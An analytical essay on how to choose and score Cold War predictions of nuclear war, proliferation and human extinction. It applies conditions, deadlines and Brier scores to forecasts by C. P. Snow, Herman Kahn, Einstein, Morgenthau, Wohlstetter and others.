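# Choosing Which Cold War Forecasts Count When Scoring Nuclear Pessimism

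## What was predicted, what happened and how a forecast is scored

Nuclear pessimism is the expectation that nuclear weapons would lead to war, cause human extinction or spread rapidly to many states. It was common during the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Scientists, strategists and senior officials all voiced it, and some gave dates. No nuclear war came, humanity is still here and only a handful of states have nuclear weapons. People who know the record well disagree about whether it is fair to dismiss all of these forecasts as errors.

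The American political scientist John Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, thinks it is. He describes the decades since 1945 as a run of "creative, if consistently unfulfilled, worst-case scenarios" and concludes that the fear behind them was understandable but excessive. He argues that there was little to fear because the leading powers had strong reasons to avoid fighting each other and to keep their crises under control, and would have done so even without the bomb. Few other states wanted it, because a nuclear arsenal is expensive, hard to build and of little military use. Mueller also thinks the fear itself did harm. He cites an estimate that the United States spent between 5.5 and 10 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and he argues that wars and sanctions meant to stop the bomb's spread have contributed to far more deaths than all nuclear explosions combined.

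In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, his Nobel Prize lecture, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) called the same absence of nuclear war a "stunning achievement", or failing that, "stunning good fortune". He too starts from a failed prediction, made by the novelist C. P. Snow in 1960, but he does not infer that the danger was small. He argues that leaders did not use nuclear weapons largely because they came to see them, whatever their size, as different in kind from other weapons. This taboo took decades to grow, a single decision might have ended it, and Schelling does not guarantee that it will last. He says nobody knows whether later governments would have held back in their own wars if President Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea or President Nixon had used them in Vietnam.

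Mueller and Schelling agree about what happened but disagree about how easily things could have gone otherwise, and a list of unfulfilled predictions cannot settle that. If a drunk driver gets home safely, the passenger who swore they would crash made a failed forecast, but the drive was still an unrealized risk, meaning a real chance of an event that has so far not happened.

In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) calls the record of predicting nuclear politics "abysmal", but he still takes the danger seriously, citing declassified papers which show that Cold War crises were often more unstable than people had believed. Gavin doubts that anyone can say why no thermonuclear war occurred. Even for the First World War, which did happen, scholars have read millions of pages and still disagree about the cause.

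A scorer can judge the forecasts one at a time. This requires a counting rule that specifies which statements to include and what makes each one right or wrong.

### The Cold War in outline

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Lindsay (2026), in *The Bombing of Nagasaki*, puts the dead at about 140,000 in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Gavin writes that as early as 1947 a third world war fought with nuclear weapons seemed almost inevitable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the 1950s both countries built hydrogen bombs, which can release a hundred times the energy of a Hiroshima-type weapon, though Mueller notes that the radius of destruction grows only about sixfold. Long-range missiles then cut the warning time for an attack to half an hour or less.

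Leaders considered using nuclear weapons more than once. During the Korean War of 1950–53, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge Truman not to use them. John Foster Dulles, secretary of state under the next president, Dwight Eisenhower, complained in 1953 of a taboo on the bomb and wanted to end that taboo. In 1955, during a standoff with China over the island of Quemoy, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling reads this remark as exhortation more than policy. Worse crises followed over West Berlin between 1958 and 1962 and over Cuba in October 1962. In Cuba, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles and blockaded the island until the Soviet government agreed to remove them. Gavin regards the Cuban crisis as arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear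 war.

Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them, was a separate worry, and China's first nuclear test in October 1964 intensified it. Until then, Gavin writes, most American policymakers regretted proliferation but thought they could do little about it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested supplying the bomb to friendly countries such as India and Japan. President Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former Pentagon official, to lead a committee on proliferation. The committee recommended every measure short of preventive attack, and its work helped lead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Cold War ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991.

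### The outcomes

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear History* (2026), a notice for an event held in August 2026, describes the two bombings of 1945 as the first and last such use, and this was still true in the first week of December 2026. Humanity has not died out either, although nobody could have recorded its extinction.

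Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), count nine nuclear-armed states, which held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia owned almost 86% of these. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), dated December 1, lists the same nine. The tenth state, South Africa, built the bomb and later gave it up.

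| State | When it acquired the bomb |
|---|---|
| United States | First test July 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | First test August 1949 |
| United Kingdom | First test October 1952 |
| France | First test February 1960 |
| China | First test October 1964 |
| Israel | About 1967, by outside estimates; Israel has never confirmed it |
| India | First test May 1974, officially "peaceful"; weapon tests May 1998 |
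| South Africa | Around 1980, without a known test; dismantled its weapons around 1990 |
| Pakistan | First tests May 1998; probably able to assemble a bomb from the late 1980s |
| North Korea | First test October 2006 |

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Which states belong on this short list depends on the counting rule. Gavin writes that eight states have built the bomb since the United States did, which matches today's owners but leaves out South Africa. Pakistan joined during the Cold War if a state counts once it can assemble a weapon, but seven years after it ended if the state must have exploded one.

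Neither SIPRI nor Democracy Now! counts Iran as a tenth present-day owner of nuclear weapons, but it is the case to watch. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13 by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, or see a uranium-enrichment plant it had declared at Isfahan. This lack of access leaves outsiders less sure of what Iran has, but it is not evidence of a finished weapon.

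These are only the outcomes so far, and a Cold War pessimist who named no date could still turn out to be right. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) warns that states are relying more on nuclear weapons while the risks of miscalculation rise. Members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons spoke of "escalating nuclear dangers" on December 4, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

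### The four parts of a forecast

A strategist in 1960 might have written, "If the arms race continues, there is a 70% chance that some state will use a nuclear weapon in war before 1971." This forecast contains an event, a deadline, a condition and a degree of confidence. Real forecasts often lack one or more of these, and much of the disagreement over the forecasting record comes from readers filling the gaps differently.

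The event scored here is the use of one nuclear weapon. "Nuclear war" might mean that, an all-out exchange between the superpowers, or the end of civilization, and these differ enormously in likelihood. Mueller complains that writers jump from one bomb on one city to the destruction of the country and then of the planet. Nuclear explosions themselves are not rare, since states have set off more than 2,000 devices in tests. Proliferation forecasts can be misread in a similar way. A capability forecast is a claim that a state could build a bomb by some date, not that it would, so it is correct if the state has the means but chooses not to build one.

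A forecast is dated if it has a deadline and open-ended if it doesn't. Time alone cannot strictly falsify an open-ended forecast, but eighty years without nuclear war make the prediction that one will happen "sooner or later" less persuasive than it was in 1950.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds, such as a continuing arms race. "War is certain unless we disarm" is also conditional, because it is a claim about a world without disarmament. The scorer has to decide whether the condition held, and this can be disputed. For example, people can disagree about whether the arms race continued through the 1970s, when the superpowers were signing treaties to limit it. Unstated conditions are harder to judge. Someone who warns of disaster usually hopes that others will act on the warning, and if they do, the disaster may not come. Gavin allows that the costly American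 policies of the Cold War may have prevented a catastrophe, but adds that such a claim is hard to prove or disprove. A strict scorer counts only the conditions that the forecaster stated, while a lenient one reads "if nothing changes" into every warning, so that hardly any warning can fail. The strict rule seems the better default, provided the scorer remembers that it will sometimes mark down a person whose warning worked.

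Forecasters' confidence ranges from "certain" to "conceivable". A hedged forecast is one that the forecaster worded as a possibility or gave a probability well below certainty. Hedging is often honest, but it also makes a forecast very difficult to prove wrong.

### Five verdicts

The invented examples below show how a scorer can use the four parts to sort statements. Each is dated 1960 and judged as of December 2026.

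| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The event happened in time, with any condition met | "China will test a nuclear bomb before 1971." |
| Failed | The deadline passed, with any condition met, and the event did not happen | "Some state will use a nuclear weapon in war before 1971." |
| Undecided | The event has not happened and the deadline lies ahead, or there is none | "Sooner or later some state will use a nuclear weapon in war." |
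| Void | The condition was not met | "If the superpowers declare war on each other, one will use nuclear weapons within a month." |
| Too vague to score | Nobody can tell what would count as the event | "The bomb will be our undoing." |

A forecast of war with no deadline can come true but can never be proved wrong. Leaving all such forecasts undecided therefore favors the pessimists, while counting them as failures faults people for missing a deadline they never set.

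The word "failed" also needs care, because it only means that the predicted event did not happen. If two strategists predict nuclear war before 1971, one with 20% confidence and the other with 100%, both forecasts have failed when 1971 arrives without a nuclear war. But the strategists did not make the same mistake, and the one with 20% confidence may not have made any.

### The Brier score

The usual way to take confidence into account is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In its common form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

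Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The strategist who gave nuclear war a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 when no war comes, and would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 had it come. The strategist who was certain of war scores 1, the worst possible score, when none comes. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

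The error is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance of war was 20%, for example, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 0% has a worse expected score of 0.20.

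But that is an average, and the 1960s happened only once. If the true chance of war was 20%, four decades in five would be peaceful, and in each of those the person who had called war impossible would score a perfect 0 and beat the person who had the risk exactly right. One peaceful decade therefore cannot show that a 20% forecast was wrong, since that forecast also made peace the more likely result. A reader who starts with even odds between a 20% risk and a 1% risk, and then sees ten years pass without war, should move only to about 55 to 45 in favor of the lower figure. If the higher figure is 90% instead of 20%, the odds move to about 91 to 9. A single peaceful decade is thus strong evidence against a confident forecast of war, and it refutes a forecast that war was certain, which gave peace no chance.

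The normal remedy is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. This is harder with nuclear war. If a hundred experts each put the risk for the 1960s at 20%, they have made a hundred forecasts of one event, and all of them score 0.04 if there is no war or 0.64 if there is. Forecasts for separate periods help more, since a steady risk compounds from year to year. When a forecast that war is certain fails, it shows only that war was not certain, and the true chance of war in that decade might have been 1% or 50%.

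## Public predictions of nuclear war

Critics of nuclear pessimism often quote C. P. Snow, a British novelist and trained physicist who had spent years recruiting scientists for the government. In December 1960 he told an audience of American scientists that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and he called this a certainty. Ten years later no bomb had gone off outside a test. However, Snow's forecast has circulated in several versions, and they should not all be judged the same way.

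### Versions of Snow's forecast

In his preface, Mueller reports that "a distinguished pundit" thought it certain in 1960 that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Later in the book he identifies the pundit as Snow and includes a condition he left out of the preface, but he words it differently in two chapters. In one, the explosions are certain unless somebody restricts nuclear armaments, and in the other they are certain if the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union continues and accelerates.

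Schelling remembered Snow predicting a bigger event, under a different condition. He recalled Snow saying on the front page of the *New York Times* that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. Schelling adds that nobody seemed to find this extravagant, and that more than four decades had since passed without such a war.

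In *The Moral Un-neutrality of Science*, an address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science that *Science* printed in January 1961, Snow described two possible courses. The nuclear powers could accept a restriction on nuclear armaments, starting with a token agreement to stop testing, though he admitted that this course carried risks. Without a test agreement, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." Snow called this second course a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

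In his text, Snow predicted a much smaller event than the thermonuclear war in Schelling's version of the forecast. He told the scientists that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness, and that the motive made no difference. An accidental nuclear explosion at an air base would therefore have fulfilled Snow's forecast but not Schelling's version of it.

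No such explosion happened, although there were accidents. In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Snow was plainly predicting a disaster, and did not mean an accident like this one or a test like China's, even though the bombs could be said to have "gone off" in both. His listeners knew that countries with bombs test them.

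### Where the certainty came from

Snow's confidence rested on statistics. Earlier that autumn he had spoken at Dartmouth College about what the mathematician Warren Weaver had called "statistical morality". In the remarks printed in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *honorary degree assembly* (1960), Snow described acts that are innocent in themselves but that a person with enough foresight can see will bring "the risks or indeed the certainty" of disease and death to strangers. He had in mind cases like radiation, where a small increase across a large enough population will kill someone, even though the victim can't be identified.

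Snow reasoned about bombs the way a life insurer reasons about deaths. An insurer can be sure that some of its customers will die this year without knowing which ones, because it has many customers and a long record of how often people die. There were many bombs, but Snow had no such record for them. Between 1961 and 1970 the two superpowers' arsenals totaled roughly 350,000 warhead-years (one warhead held for one year is one warhead-year). For a 99% chance of at least one accidental explosion in that time, the chance of any given warhead exploding in a year would have had to be about one in 76,000, assuming that accidents were independent of one another. Snow had no way of knowing whether the real figure was higher or lower. Folly and madness are even harder to treat as a steady rate, since they depend on a few leaders in a few crises.

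His argument supports the weaker claim that more weapons in more hands mean more chances for something to go wrong, but not the claim that nuclear war is certain or will happen by a particular date.

Mueller is amused by Snow's deadline. He passes on mock advice that prophets of doom should predict catastrophe five to ten years ahead, which is soon enough to frighten an audience but far enough off for people to forget if nothing happens. Snow, he says, seems to have understood this. He may be right, but the deadline also lets anyone check the forecast. Without it, Snow would be harder to fault today, though his claim would have been less useful to the people who heard it.

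### Whether Snow's condition was met

Schelling's version is easy to judge because no country drastically reduced its arsenal. The US government declassified the American figures below in 2010, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | about 4,200 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 8,300 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | about 11,600 |

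The combined total rose from about 20,000 to about 38,000 in the ten years that Snow's forecast covered. If the forecast's condition was "unless they cut drastically", that condition was met throughout, and the forecast failed.

The arms race continued, but whether it accelerated depends on whether one counts warheads or missiles. The United States added more than 6,000 warheads in 1960, about 3,600 in 1961 and only 80 in 1967, after which its stockpile shrank. Soviet production rose slowly but didn't make up the difference, so the growth in warheads slowed almost as soon as Snow spoke. Missile building sped up a great deal. Each side had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1960, and Mueller notes that each eventually built more than 1,000. Missiles that arrive within half an hour arguably matter more to the risk of war than extra bombs in storage, so a scorer could reasonably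 say that the race accelerated in the way Snow feared.

The test agreement is a bigger difficulty because Snow had made "no agreement on tests" part of the course that led to certain disaster, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain reached an agreement less than three years later. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces the idea of a test ban to the mid-1950s. The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests continued.

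This may not have been the agreement he meant. He wanted testing to stop, but it only moved underground. He also wanted the token agreement to lead to real limits on weapons, whereas Mueller observes that the agreements of the early 1960s did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity "in the slightest". But Mueller grants that relations improved after them and that fear of war faded.

| Version | Event by the end of 1970 | Condition | Verdict |
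|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller's preface | Several nuclear weapons go off | None | Failed |
| Mueller, on restriction | Some bombs go off | Nobody restricts nuclear armaments | Failed, unless the 1963 treaty counts as a restriction |
| Mueller, on the arms race | Some bombs go off | The arms race continues and accelerates | Failed if missiles are the measure, void if warheads are |
| Schelling | Thermonuclear war | No drastic cut in arsenals | Failed |
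| Snow's own text | Some bombs go off, by accident or on purpose | No test agreement, an accelerating race, more countries joining | Void if the 1963 treaty counts as an agreement on tests |

Each version presents the outcome as certain, so wherever the verdict is "failed" the Brier score is 1.

A strict reader of Snow's words should mark his forecast void. That would be too lenient, though, because he argued that only two courses existed. Either the powers restrained themselves and ran some risk, or they didn't and met disaster. Instead, they signed a partial test ban and kept building missiles, and no bomb went off. Snow's argument left no room for that outcome, so the choice he offered his audience was false even if his dated forecast is void.

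### Herman Kahn's two dates

Herman Kahn was an American physicist turned strategist, famous for calmly analyzing how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war. In *On Thermonuclear War*, published in 1960, he wrote of his "firm belief" that unless strategy received "more serious and sober thought", the world would not reach the year 2000 "without a cataclysm", and "maybe not even the year 1965". Mueller quotes the passage alongside Snow's as another example of alarm from the same period.

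Kahn was firm about the 2000 deadline but raised 1965 only as a possibility. "Cataclysm" is vague, but in a book on thermonuclear war it must mean something on the scale of a large nuclear war, and none had happened by either date. Whether the forecast was wrong therefore depends on whether people thought harder about strategy, since Kahn predicted a cataclysm only if they did not.

People did think harder. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute to do so, the superpowers installed a direct communications link in 1963, and during the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorized use. A scorer could therefore call the forecast void, and Kahn could claim some of the credit. But nobody can say how much thought would have been enough. Kahn's defenders can say that the world thought hard enough because war did not come, and if it had come in 1983 they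 could have said the opposite. Outsiders can check Snow's conditions, which refer to treaties and arsenals, but they can judge Kahn's only by whether the cataclysm arrived, so no result could count against his forecast.

He also changed his mind in public. In 1965, the earlier of his two dates, he spoke to the Overseas Press Club in New York on the likelihood of nuclear war in the twentieth century. According to WNYC's *Herman Kahn on World Annihilation, 1965* (2012), an archive note on the recording, he said the outlook was safer and calmer than five years before. He thought the biggest change was that nuclear weapons were likely to spread more slowly, since several countries that could build them were hesitating or had decided against it. The American government's restraint also surprised him. He thought it probably would not consider using nuclear weapons in Vietnam even if many of its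 troops were in grave danger. He warned that if the weapons spread over the next twenty years or so, many small wars might follow, though not necessarily nuclear ones.

A scorer who counts only the sentence from 1960 misses this revision. Forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes, and a fair record would include the later, calmer judgment with its date.

Kahn sometimes put a number on the danger. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, a broadcast about the year 2000, the host paraphrases him as saying that a risk of only 1 in 50 amounts to a 50% chance of nuclear war by 2000, and that this is too much to bear. The host doesn't say what period the 1 in 50 covers, but the figures fit if it is the chance of war in each year, given no earlier war. Starting in 1965, the chance of avoiding war for 35 years would then be 0.98^35, or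 about 49%, which leaves a 51% chance of war.

At even odds, Kahn's Brier score for the rest of the century would be 0.25. If "firm belief" meant something like 90%, the score would be 0.81. Both statements are Kahn's and concern the same deadline, so whoever compiles the record decides which one represents him. The host's version is also more an illustration ("even if there were only 1 in 50") than an estimate, so it shows how Kahn argued about risk but doesn't establish how high he believed the risk was.

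A Hudson Institute account of Kahn's work quotes him defending numbers as the only way to communicate even an intuition accurately. He conceded that they can give a false appearance of certainty, and said he had taken care to use words such as "could", "may" and "might" with some frequency. He also wrote in 1960 that it was "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. This forecast is hedged, and it applies only to an uncontrolled race, which arms-control treaties make it doubtful that the world had. It is more modest than Snow's claim of certainty, and later events do not refute it.

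### Grew, Einstein and Morgenthau

In a private memorandum in May 1945, Joseph Grew, a senior State Department official and former ambassador to Japan, called a future war between the United States and the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world." Mueller lists this among the nuclear fears that followed the Second World War, but Grew wrote it almost three months before Hiroshima, and the memorandum was about Soviet power in Europe. He was predicting a war with whatever weapons the two countries might have. His forecast belongs in a list of failed Cold War predictions, but a scorer of nuclear pessimism should probably leave it out.

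If Grew's forecast is included, it counts as a failure. He thought that war with the Soviet Union might come within a very few years, but he gave no firm deadline. Such a war became impossible at the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Soviet pilots did secretly fight American ones over Korea in the early 1950s, but Grew was warning of a far larger conflict.

Albert Einstein's best-known prediction also dates from 1945, when he wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly*, "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." He explained that he was saying only that war was sure to come, not when. He added that this had been true before the atomic bomb, which had changed only how destructive a war would be. To prevent war, he proposed a world government with control over military force.

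Einstein's condition has held ever since, as there are still sovereign nations with great power, but it is unclear what kind of war he was predicting. If any war counts, the forecast came true within five years in Korea, where American and Chinese armies fought each other. If he meant a world war fought with nuclear weapons, which is how Mueller and most other readers take him, the forecast is undecided and could remain so for centuries. Mueller complains that atomic scientists expressed such views with "an evangelical certainty they would never have used in discussing the physical world". That is a fair criticism of Einstein's confidence, but it does not show that his forecast failed.

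Mueller has better evidence that some of these statements were not really forecasts. Einstein hoped that the bomb would "intimidate the human race" into putting international affairs in order. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wanted to preserve civilization "by scaring men into rationality". Another scientist thought "the preaching of doom" was the only dependable tactic. People who are trying to frighten others may exaggerate how likely they think war is. The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating their honest probability, but a scorer cannot tell from it whether they have done so. A scorer who reads "inevitable" as 100% may therefore be measuring a campaigner's rhetoric.

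That excuse does not apply to Hans Morgenthau, who was among the most influential American scholars of international relations and belonged to the realist school, which explains politics between states mainly by their pursuit of power. In 1979 he said that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war", which he specified as a strategic nuclear war. He said he did not believe anything could be done to prevent it, so he asked nobody to act. He predicted a clear event with total confidence and gave neither a condition nor a date.

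Mueller took the words from a 1985 book by the international lawyer Francis Boyle, to whom Morgenthau had made the remark in conversation. Boyle also recorded that Morgenthau thought the international system was too unstable to survive for long. Morgenthau did not expect to live to see the war, but he was afraid Boyle might. Morgenthau was 75 and died the following year. Boyle was 29, and a man of that age could expect to live about another 45 years, so Morgenthau's fear covered the period up to roughly the mid-2020s.

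### Wohlstetter and the cost of hedging

Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked largely for the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the assumption, which he found among both critics and supporters of American defense policy, that a general thermonuclear war was "extremely unlikely". He thought the balance between the two sides was "precarious", whereas most people reasoned that neither side would attack because each could destroy the other. But he never predicted war the way Snow or Morgenthau did.

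Wohlstetter argued that a country deters its enemy only if it can still strike back after a surprise attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if all ten thousand missiles came down on those ten bombers, the chance of any one bomber surviving would be on the order of one in a million, even if the bombers were dispersed and well sheltered. Even if some survived, the defender would still have to decide to retaliate, communicate the decision, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defenses and destroy the target. The Soviet Union could also choose the time and method of attack that suited it best.

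He concluded from this that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible" and would take sustained effort. He warned that at critical moments in that decade "we may not have the power to deter attack."

Mueller thinks that strategists of this kind did much to create the alarm. In his view, they worked out in detail what an attacker could do but barely asked whether Soviet leaders wanted to do it. He points out that the United States could attack Canada with little fear of military retaliation, and that something other than Canadian arms evidently prevents an attack. Mueller's notes also refer to Wohlstetter's later remark, in the papers collected in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), that he had never thought the likelihood large.

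Wohlstetter's 1958 wording suggests that he did not later misrepresent his earlier views. Someone can deny that war is "extremely unlikely" and still think it unlikely. A person who put the chance of war in the 1960s at 10% could have written every sentence quoted above and later said truthfully that the likelihood was never large. Wohlstetter was describing how easily the balance could break under pressure, and he left open how often that pressure would come.

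This caution carried little risk for him. If war had broken out in 1965, his essay would have become a famous warning, and since it didn't, he could say that he had never expected it. The phrase "may not have the power to deter" is compatible with either outcome, so it is too vague to score as a forecast of war. A numerical probability would have carried some risk. If he had put the chance of war at 10%, his Brier score would have been 0.01 after a peaceful decade and 0.81 after a war.

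Parts of the essay can be checked. Wohlstetter expected a vast increase in the weight of attack that the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning, and he treated the early 1960s as a time of particular danger. The Soviet missile force was tiny at the start of the decade, when American bombers and missiles far outnumbered it, but it later became huge. Meanwhile, the United States did much of what he wanted, putting missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines, where a surprise attack could not easily destroy them. The danger he described came later than he suggested, when American forces were better prepared. He may have been too pessimistic about the timing but still have given useful advice.

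The essay is also evidence against the common view that everybody in the period expected war. Wohlstetter lists many people who believed that mutual terror had made a general war improbable, including Winston Churchill, the French writer Raymond Aron, the British physicist Patrick Blackett, the leaders of both American parties and almost all writers on military affairs. The diplomat George Kennan called American worries about surprise attack simply obsessive. Wohlstetter had a reason to exaggerate the consensus he was attacking, but he did name real people. His list is hard to reconcile with Schelling's recollection that nobody found Snow extravagant two years later. One possible explanation is that many people thought a deliberate attack unlikely but still found it plausible that something would eventually go wrong.

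### Whether open-ended forecasts are merely early

Neither Einstein nor Morgenthau set a deadline for his prediction of nuclear war, so under a strict counting rule neither has missed one.

The defense succeeds partly because calling nuclear war "inevitable" implies little about how soon it will happen. If the annual risk stays at any fixed level above zero, war becomes almost certain given enough time. There is an even chance of war within 69 years at an annual risk of 1%, and within nearly 700 years at 0.1%. Someone who believes either figure can call war inevitable, but someone who believes the lower one should expect many generations to pass without nuclear war. War is also not inevitable if the risk fades quickly enough. If the annual risk began at 2% and fell by a tenth of its value every year, the chance of war ever happening would be only about 18%.

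Speakers who call war "inevitable" seldom mean only that it will happen at some unspecified time. Mueller describes a popular belief after 1945 that a third world war would come about twenty years after the second, because the second had come about twenty years after the first. The historian Arnold Toynbee wrote in 1950 that recent wars had followed one another in an ascending order of intensity and that the last one was not the climax. An audience that believed in such a pattern would have taken "war is inevitable" to mean war in its own lifetime or its children's. Other speakers were more explicit about timing, as Jonathan Schell was when he used the word "soon" in his antinuclear writing of 1982. When the director of the CIA said before China's first test that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable", he almost certainly meant a war well before the twenty-second century.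 China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and no nuclear war has occurred in the more than sixty years since.

A scorer can take implied time scales into account without inventing a hard deadline. One way is to estimate how soon the speaker seems to have thought war was as likely as not, then calculate how likely the peace since then would have been. Suppose Morgenthau in 1979 would have given even odds of nuclear war within ten years. At a constant risk, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 4%, so the peace is strong evidence against his forecast. If he meant even odds within 25 years, the chance was about 27%, and the peace is only weak evidence against it. If he meant fifty years, the chance was slightly better than even, and the peace so far is almost no evidence of whether he was right.

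His words to Boyle suggest something in the middle of that range. He thought that the system could not survive for long, but not that war would come in the year or two he expected to live. On this reading, his forecast has done badly, although the scorer has to rely on a remark in conversation and a fear worded as a possibility. Einstein should be treated differently because he explicitly refused to say when war would come, though listeners may have assumed a date anyway.

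A forecast's score should also depend on whether the reasons behind it still hold. In 1979, Morgenthau claimed that the world was moving toward a third world war and that nothing could prevent it. Ten years later the Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved without a war between the superpowers. If a nuclear war begins in 2040 over a dispute that did not exist in 1979, his prediction will be literally true. But the movement he described will have stopped half a century earlier, so it would be generous to call him early. Einstein's reasoning has held up better, since he blamed the existence of powerful sovereign states, which still exist.

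## Predictions of human extinction

Snow, Kahn and Morgenthau predicted explosions, a cataclysm or a war, but none of them predicted, in the lines people quote, that nobody would survive. Very few famous people ever did. Most well-known statements about the end of mankind offer a choice, describe what a war would do if one came, or come from novels and films. Eighty years without nuclear war is much stronger evidence against some of these statements than against others.

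### Who said that everyone would die

The closest thing to a flat prediction of extinction comes from H. G. Wells, the English novelist who had imagined atomic bombs as early as 1914. Mueller reports that Wells, in his last writings, declared that "the end of everything we call life" was close at hand and that nobody could evade it. Mueller treats this as part of the despair that followed the Second World War and the bomb. But the words come from *Mind at the End of Its Tether*, a short book of 1945 that Wells, old and ill, seems to have written mostly before Hiroshima. Wells complained that the universe itself had turned against life, so the best-known unconditional prediction of extinction is barely about nuclear weapons. He also allowed that a small, highly adaptable minority might survive.

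Either-or warnings are much more common, and Wells also wrote an early one. A character in his screenplay for the 1936 film *Things to Come* says that if we don't end war, war will end us. President Kennedy told the United Nations almost the same thing in 1961. Both warnings imply that humanity cannot survive if wars continue. Wars have continued and humanity has survived so far, but neither warning sets a date.

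The American writer Jonathan Schell wrote in *The Fate of the Earth*, an essay and book of 1982 that became a focus of the antinuclear movement, that one day, and probably soon, people would either "sink into the final coma" or rid the earth of nuclear weapons. He said he trusted and believed that they would choose abolition, so quoting only the first alternative misrepresents him. If the passage was a forecast, it was one of disarmament. States have since scrapped most of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed in the mid-1980s but kept about 12,000, an outcome that matches neither of Schell's alternatives.

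Schell also wrote that calling extinction certain would misrepresent the evidence, as would ruling it out. He argued that because extinction would be final, nobody has the right to gamble on even a modest chance of it. This is a moral argument about risk, so the absence of a war cannot refute it.

The historian William McNeill was more definite. Mueller notes that McNeill, in a book of the same period, thought that without global control of atomic weapons there would probably be "sudden and total annihilation of the human species". Global control never came, but McNeill gave no deadline. The physicist Joseph Rotblat hedged more, writing in New Humanist (1972) that the species was "now in danger of becoming extinct".

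Talk of human extinction is older than the atomic bomb. Mueller quotes Winston Churchill, between the world wars, saying that mankind now had the tools for its own extermination, and Sigmund Freud writing in 1930 that men could easily kill one another "to the last man". The British prime minister Stanley Baldwin thought the next war would wipe out European civilization. His forecast failed, because European civilization survived the war, though tens of millions of people died. Churchill's and Freud's claims are harder to judge, since they described what people could do, and no air force dropped poison gas on Europe's cities.

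Fiction went further than any of these writers. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), which Stanley Kramer filmed in 1959, the last people alive wait in Melbourne for a radioactive cloud to reach them from the north. The book does not belong in a record of forecasts, because Shute could write it without thinking its events likely, but it probably affected how people pictured nuclear war. The novel's premise was doubtful even then. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who warned of extinction more persistently than almost anyone, observed in 1961 that fallout tends not to cross the equator.

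### Russell's three possibilities

Russell also made the forecast that critics of nuclear pessimism quote most often on this subject, and that people now bring into arguments about artificial intelligence. Mueller's essay for the Cato Institute dates it to 1951, and UnHerd (2021) to 1950. It first appeared in a book in 1950, at the start of "The Future of Mankind", a chapter of *Unpopular Essays*, whose preface Russell dated April 1950. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed the essay for American readers in 1951, which probably explains the later date.

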